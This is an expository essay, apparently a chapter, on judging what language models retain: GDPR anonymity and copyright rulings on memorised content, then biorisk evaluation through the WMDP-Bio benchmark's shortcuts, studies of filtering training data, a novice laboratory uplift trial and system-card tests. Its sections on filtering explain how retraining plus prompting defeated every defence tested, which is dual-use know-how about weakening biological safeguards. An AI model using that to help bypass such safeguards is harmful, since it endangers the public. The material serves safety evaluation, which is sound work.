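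The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, so whether it covers a model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In slides about its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives two conditions for anonymity. It must be very unlikely that anyone could directly extract personal data used to create the model, or obtain such data through queries. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes the board's view that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Each authority therefore has to assess models case by case.

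The condition about queries seems to cover factual recall as well as recitation, because a stranger who asks for someone's phone number and gets it has obtained personal data, however the model words its answer. If so, a low recitation rate would not be enough to show that a model is anonymous.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view a few months earlier. In a discussion paper, the Hamburg DPA (2024) explained that a language model works with tokens, so phrases and whole sentences do not go into it directly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, the authority concluded that a stored model contains no personal data, so storing one is not processing under the GDPR. People could still request information, correction or deletion concerning the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the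 model.

The point about tokens is correct but supports little, because a model that processes text as tokens can still output them in their original order, as Llama 3.1 70B did with almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The practical part of Hamburg's position is stronger, because a person can check an output and complain about it, but nobody can yet inspect the weights for a phone number. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

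The Munich Regional Court's ruling of 11 November 2025 in GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned copyright rather than privacy. Meese reports that the court found the model contained the nine song lyrics at issue in a reproducible form, and that this was itself copying, separate from the copying in the output. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, adds that the court considered it enough that the model could reproduce the lyrics recognizably, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

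The court inferred what was in the model from its output. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a song, and the judges compared the answers with the original lyrics without knowing exactly what was in the training data. This reasoning is sound for long and distinctive lyrics, but it would be much weaker for a short or predictable text. Also, a song that the model fails to produce may still be in the weights.

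The ruling is not final. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reported that OpenAI was appealing. OpenAI says that the court misunderstood how models work, and that models learn statistical relationships instead of storing copies that anyone can call up. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an entry in the law firm's overview of AI cases, lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

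Other rulings are divided too. The same Munich court decided against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the judges again treated a stored work as a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Suno has said it will appeal. The High Court in London had already rejected a similar argument by Getty Images against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. The High Court held that the weights neither contain nor reproduce the copyrighted works, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest ruling*.

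An opinion for the EU's highest court shows why an answer in copyright law may not settle the question for privacy. In a case about a Hungarian publisher's complaint over Google's chatbot Gemini, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar said that copyright does not protect the "mere facts" in a news report, only the way it expresses them (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules*). He also considers that EU law generally allows developers to train models on protected works. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

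Tests of exact and near copying measure roughly what matters for copyright, but the GDPR protects any information that relates to an identifiable person, however it is worded. Copyright doesn't protect a fact such as Joan Tebbutt's phone number, so a model could pass every test of copying and still give out personal data whenever someone asks how to reach her.

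## Judging an estimate of dangerous capability

A model has a dangerous capability if it can help someone cause serious harm, for example by guiding them through the production of a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test this by letting people try, so developers and governments rely on indirect evidence, such as the contents of the training corpus, the model's answers to questions about biology, and its usefulness in safer laboratory work. They usually want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they already have, such as a search engine.

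People often overestimate the danger by inferring that a model knows a document's content because the document was in its training data, or that it can guide a piece of work because it can answer questions about that work. They also often underestimate the danger by inferring that a model does not know a document's content because it cannot recite the document, or that it lacks an ability because its developer removed the relevant documents from the training data.

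### Hazardous documents in the corpus

Experiments with harmless text suggest that a model trained on a corpus containing a hazardous technical paper may not know what the paper says. A single pass over ordinary text leaves little lasting trace on average, and Allen-Zhu and Li's small models often failed to recall facts that appeared in only one wording. An auditor who finds such a paper in a public corpus has good reason to test models trained on that corpus, but can't conclude from the paper's presence alone that they know its contents.

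If a paper's central facts are too dangerous to ask about, an auditor can ask the model about harmless details that appear only in that paper, such as an unusual instrument or the town where the researchers worked. A correct answer would show that the model retained something from the paper, though not necessarily the dangerous part.

The auditor might also run an extraction test, find that the model cannot recite the paper, and wrongly conclude that it does not know the content. If 200 papers describe a laboratory method in different words, a model may learn the method without being able to recite any of the papers. In the biography experiments, varied wording helped models recall facts. VaultGemma could answer some quiz questions even though its developers detected no memorized text in it. An extraction rate measures copying, so a low rate has almost no bearing on whether a model has hazardous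 knowledge.

### Shortcuts in a multiple-choice test

Asking questions is a better test of knowledge, but publishing questions about real hazards would be dangerous. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, whose questions cover related but harmless knowledge. One of the most widely used is WMDP-Bio (WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy"). Experts developed its 1,273 questions about biology that is close to dangerous work. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

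O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that a much higher score requires no knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46 per cent of the questions. Three language models that were given only the options, without the questions, chose correctly 50 to 55 per cent of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 32 per cent of the benchmark. If each had picked at random, they would all have been right on fewer than 2 per cent.

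A question about the Tebbutt Clocks page could have the same flaw. Suppose it asks why the bob of a slow clock has to go up, and the options are "to keep it dry", "to make it heavier", "to balance the case" and "to shorten the pendulum, so that each swing takes less time". Someone who has never seen a pendulum clock would probably choose the last option, because it is the longest and the only one that mentions time.

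Some of the models' success without seeing the questions may reflect real knowledge, since a model that has learned some biology could pick out the only true statement among four. Even so, a score of 50 per cent on the full benchmark does not show that a model could answer any of the questions without the options.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models could guess, leaving 868. The second uses 1,076 questions without showing the model the answer options. Instead, the tester calculates the probability the model gives to each answer separately, adjusts it for the answer's length, and counts the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice.

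### Removing dual-use biology from the corpus

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested what happens when a developer removes text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, before training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and questions with answers.

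The filter used 6,178 of the technical terms that a language model listed from about 15,000 papers on topics close to the hazard. Its stronger version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from the final stage. The models trained on the filtered data went through some of the remaining documents more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

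The researchers deliberately chose a filter that removes too much. On a set of labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, the term list flagged 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were target documents.

The results for the unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter were:

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
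| All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 that three models guessed from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| The 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% |

The unfiltered model's results are another reason not to judge what a model can do by its training data. The model trained on all the documents the filter would have removed, along with many scientific papers, and still got most of the 868 harder questions wrong.

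The estimate of the filtered model's knowledge depends on the version of the test. With the usual correction for guessing, the estimate is about 20 per cent of the answers on the full benchmark, 13 per cent on the 868 harder questions, and none on the questions asked without options. Even 13 per cent may be too high, because the three models given only the options must have answered between 27 and 34 per cent of those 868 questions correctly. The filtered model's score of 34.7 per cent is hardly better than what a model can get by guessing well from the options.

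A filtered model could also do badly because the filter removed many multiple-choice questions about biology, leaving it less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents that didn't cover the filtered topics. Both models' scores on the harder questions rose by about 2 percentage points, so the gap between them remained. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

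O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered models even less knowledgeable by training them on deliberately false biology, but this often raised their scores on the proxy test. The rise was misleading, because false text should not teach a model true facts. The researchers suspect that the training made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them exploit cues in the answer options. Training on FictionalQA's invented stories likewise improved models' answers about events they had never trained on.

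### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

The filter had little effect on how well the models could use a text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered topics. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and very easy with it. Both the filtered and the unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

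The filter had therefore removed facts but left the model able to read a technical passage and answer from it. Similarly, the curvature edit to OLMo-2 damaged closed-book answers more than open-book ones. A developer who says a filtered model lacks hazardous knowledge may be right about the model alone, but the claim does not extend to a product that can search the web or read a document the user uploads.

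O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may offer little uplift, because a person could find the same information by using the tool directly. This is a good argument when the answer is in one easily found passage, as it was in their test. It is weaker when the work requires finding many papers, reconciling them and applying them to a new problem. A novice might be unable to do this even with every paper available, and the test did not measure whether the models could.

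Someone with a copy of a model's weights can also train it further. Restoring the missing knowledge took much longer in the filtered models than in models whose developers had added safeguards after training, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a very large amount of retraining in absolute terms. They also found that retraining combined with supplying the information in the prompt defeated every defence they tried. Removing documents therefore delays someone who has the weights, the withheld text and enough expertise, but does not stop them.

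### Medical text and models of different sizes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. For some models, they dropped whole documents from the training data. For others, they removed only the medical tokens, which keeps more of the useful text.

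Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. The researchers measured this effect by calculating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, this was about one-thirtieth of the computing power used to train the model without medical documents, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used for the model without medical tokens. Even these models are small, so the trend may not continue at the size of current ones.

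On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance, but they were not noticeably worse on subjects outside medicine and biology. In free answers to common health questions, models trained without medical tokens did roughly ten times worse on correctness than the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

These results mainly show a loss of facts and vocabulary. Some of the exam questions describe a patient and require a decision, which also takes skill. But a model that doesn't know what the medical terms mean will fail such a question even if it can reason about a patient. To find out whether the model also lacked the skill, a tester would have to supply the medical facts in the prompt and write new cases.

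For their filter, Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to recognize tokens that convey medical knowledge, assuming that these are roughly the tokens that make a model better at medicine. They acknowledge that some text improves an ability without containing any knowledge of the subject. For example, a page on how to read graphs might help a model interpret a patient's test results.

A model can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents, some of which contained short passages of French. Its developers found that they could get it to produce some basic French. A developer who removes only documents that are mainly about a hazard could therefore leave enough scattered text for a model to learn something about that hazard.

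### Viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied the same idea to models that read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to predict hidden letters. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

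A protein model cannot state a fact in words, so we judge it by how well it makes predictions. Models of every size were worse at predicting hidden letters in viral protein sequences when trained without viral proteins. The two largest sizes were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Performance on both tests hardly changed for other proteins.

The filtered models kept part of the skill of predicting mutations in viral proteins. The researchers correlated each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Training on other proteins therefore gave the models some ability to predict mutations in viral ones, but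 most of the improvement required viral data.

The loss was also very uneven. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the measured decline in predicting hidden letters, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any other family. The researchers restored nearly all the lost performance at modest cost by training the filtered models further on the withheld proteins. They caution that their scores measure predictions about viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm.

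Filtering is generally most reliable for precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering works for scientific facts but has been much less successful at preventing toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge. Filtering should also be less reliable for a skill that draws on many subjects and has no single source.

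### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that answers questions about laboratory work can still be of little help to someone in a lab, who has to know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand. To measure how much models help novices, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates.

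The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block hazardous answers. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks that model the laboratory stages of producing a virus. They worked alone, without a written procedure, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

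The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI hindered the participants, because two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of people with it would complete the sequence. At the success rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

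Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Only basic training in measuring liquids had more successes than this task. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to AI making it more than two and a half times as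 likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

The trial also gives some idea of why good answers did not lead to more success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have been able to tell. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

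### Newer models and other users

The trial doesn't show whether the models available now provide uplift. Most of the models in it dated from the first half of 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only from the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 only from the 35th. A newer model might avoid the mistakes with genetic sequences, guide its user more actively or give better advice from photographs. But if the main obstacle is manual skill, better answers might make little difference. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and people in this trial, not to AI in general.

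The participants were beginners, so the results do not show how much AI would help people with years of laboratory experience, who might cause the most concern and could ask better questions and spot errors. The study left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real project harder than the trial. But participants had only eight weeks and could work only during study hours, limits that a real project might not have.

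AI seems to help novices much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert results.

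The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures accuracy on written problems and the second measures success at physical tasks, with different people and models. Still, the contrast between them is a good reason not to use the first to estimate the second. In the computer study, the models often did better alone than novices using them did, so even on written problems a model's own score can overstate what a beginner will achieve with it.

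### Tests in developers' system cards

Developers publish many of their tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Recent cards usually list several kinds of biological test separately:

| Kind of test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | "Biorisk knowledge" in OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Whether the model can answer closed-ended questions about biology relevant to the risk |
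| Troubleshooting | "TroubleshootingBench" in the same card | Whether the model can find and fix errors in written laboratory procedures |
| Uplift trial | "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 | How much better people do with the model |

In its overview of these tests, OpenAI describes TroubleshootingBench as a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by doing the work. Such a test is closer to guiding an experiment than a factual quiz is. But an expert still describes the problem to the model in writing, whereas a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong or may describe it badly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, and for evaluations by two outside bodies, SecureBio and the US government's CAISI.

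Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported results from knowledge questions separately from those of uplift trials. After considering all its results, the company could not rule out that the model would provide enough uplift to require its third level of safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists written virology tasks separately from an uplift trial.

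Hong and colleagues point out that most published studies of uplift have asked people to find information or write a plan, and that earlier laboratory studies were rare and either very short or limited to about ten people. A "trial" described in a system card may therefore have involved no laboratory work, so a reader should check what the participants had to produce, what the comparison group could use, and whether the participants were novices or experts.

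A model may help novices and experts to different degrees, so an estimate for novices alone would miss the risk from experts. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic is less certain how far the model might speed up the work of people who already have expertise.

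An overall conclusion, such as "the uplift is limited", is also a judgement rather than a test score. Two readers could accept every score in a card and still disagree about its conclusion because they differ on how much written answers help in practice.

### Refusals and safeguards

A model can also score low because it refused to answer. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 80 per cent of the others right, its raw score is 40 per cent, which could look like ignorance. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in two of its tests. It therefore corrects for refusals when it compares models. The correction assumes that a model would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which may not be true if it refused the hardest or most hazardous ones.

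The same model can also be available with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A test of Fable 5.1 can show what an ordinary user is likely to get from it, but not what the underlying model knows or could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

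### Factual scores as an early warning

The great practical advantage of factual tests is speed. A developer can run the same questions on every new model, even during training, and compare the results. Anyone who waits for a trial of each model will always be judging an old one. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published their results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

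Factual scores should rise before the danger does, or at about the same time, because a model needs the relevant facts to guide an experiment without outside sources. A false alarm means extra testing for the developer and perhaps a delay, while a missed danger could lead to deaths. By this reasoning, a high score on a proxy benchmark is enough reason to add safeguards before anyone has demonstrated uplift in a laboratory.

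The main objection is that models have had alarming scores for some time. Hong and colleagues note that leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, yet the novices in their trial gained little measurable benefit from AI. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, both far above the actual results. If nearly every new model gets a high score, the score cannot be used to distinguish a model that helps slightly from one that helps a great deal.

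A closed-book test can also understate the danger. A developer could filter the training data until the model scores near chance on WMDP-Bio, then release it with a search tool that supplies the missing facts. The product's users might be able to do almost as much as before, despite the model's lower score.

The objection rules out using a factual score as an estimate of how dangerous a model is, but factual tests can still help developers decide what to test next. If a new model scores much higher than its predecessor on questions without answer options, its developer should run troubleshooting tests straight away, then an uplift trial if the troubleshooting scores have risen too. A low score should not end the investigation until the developer has corrected for refusals and repeated the test with the search tools and documents that users will have.
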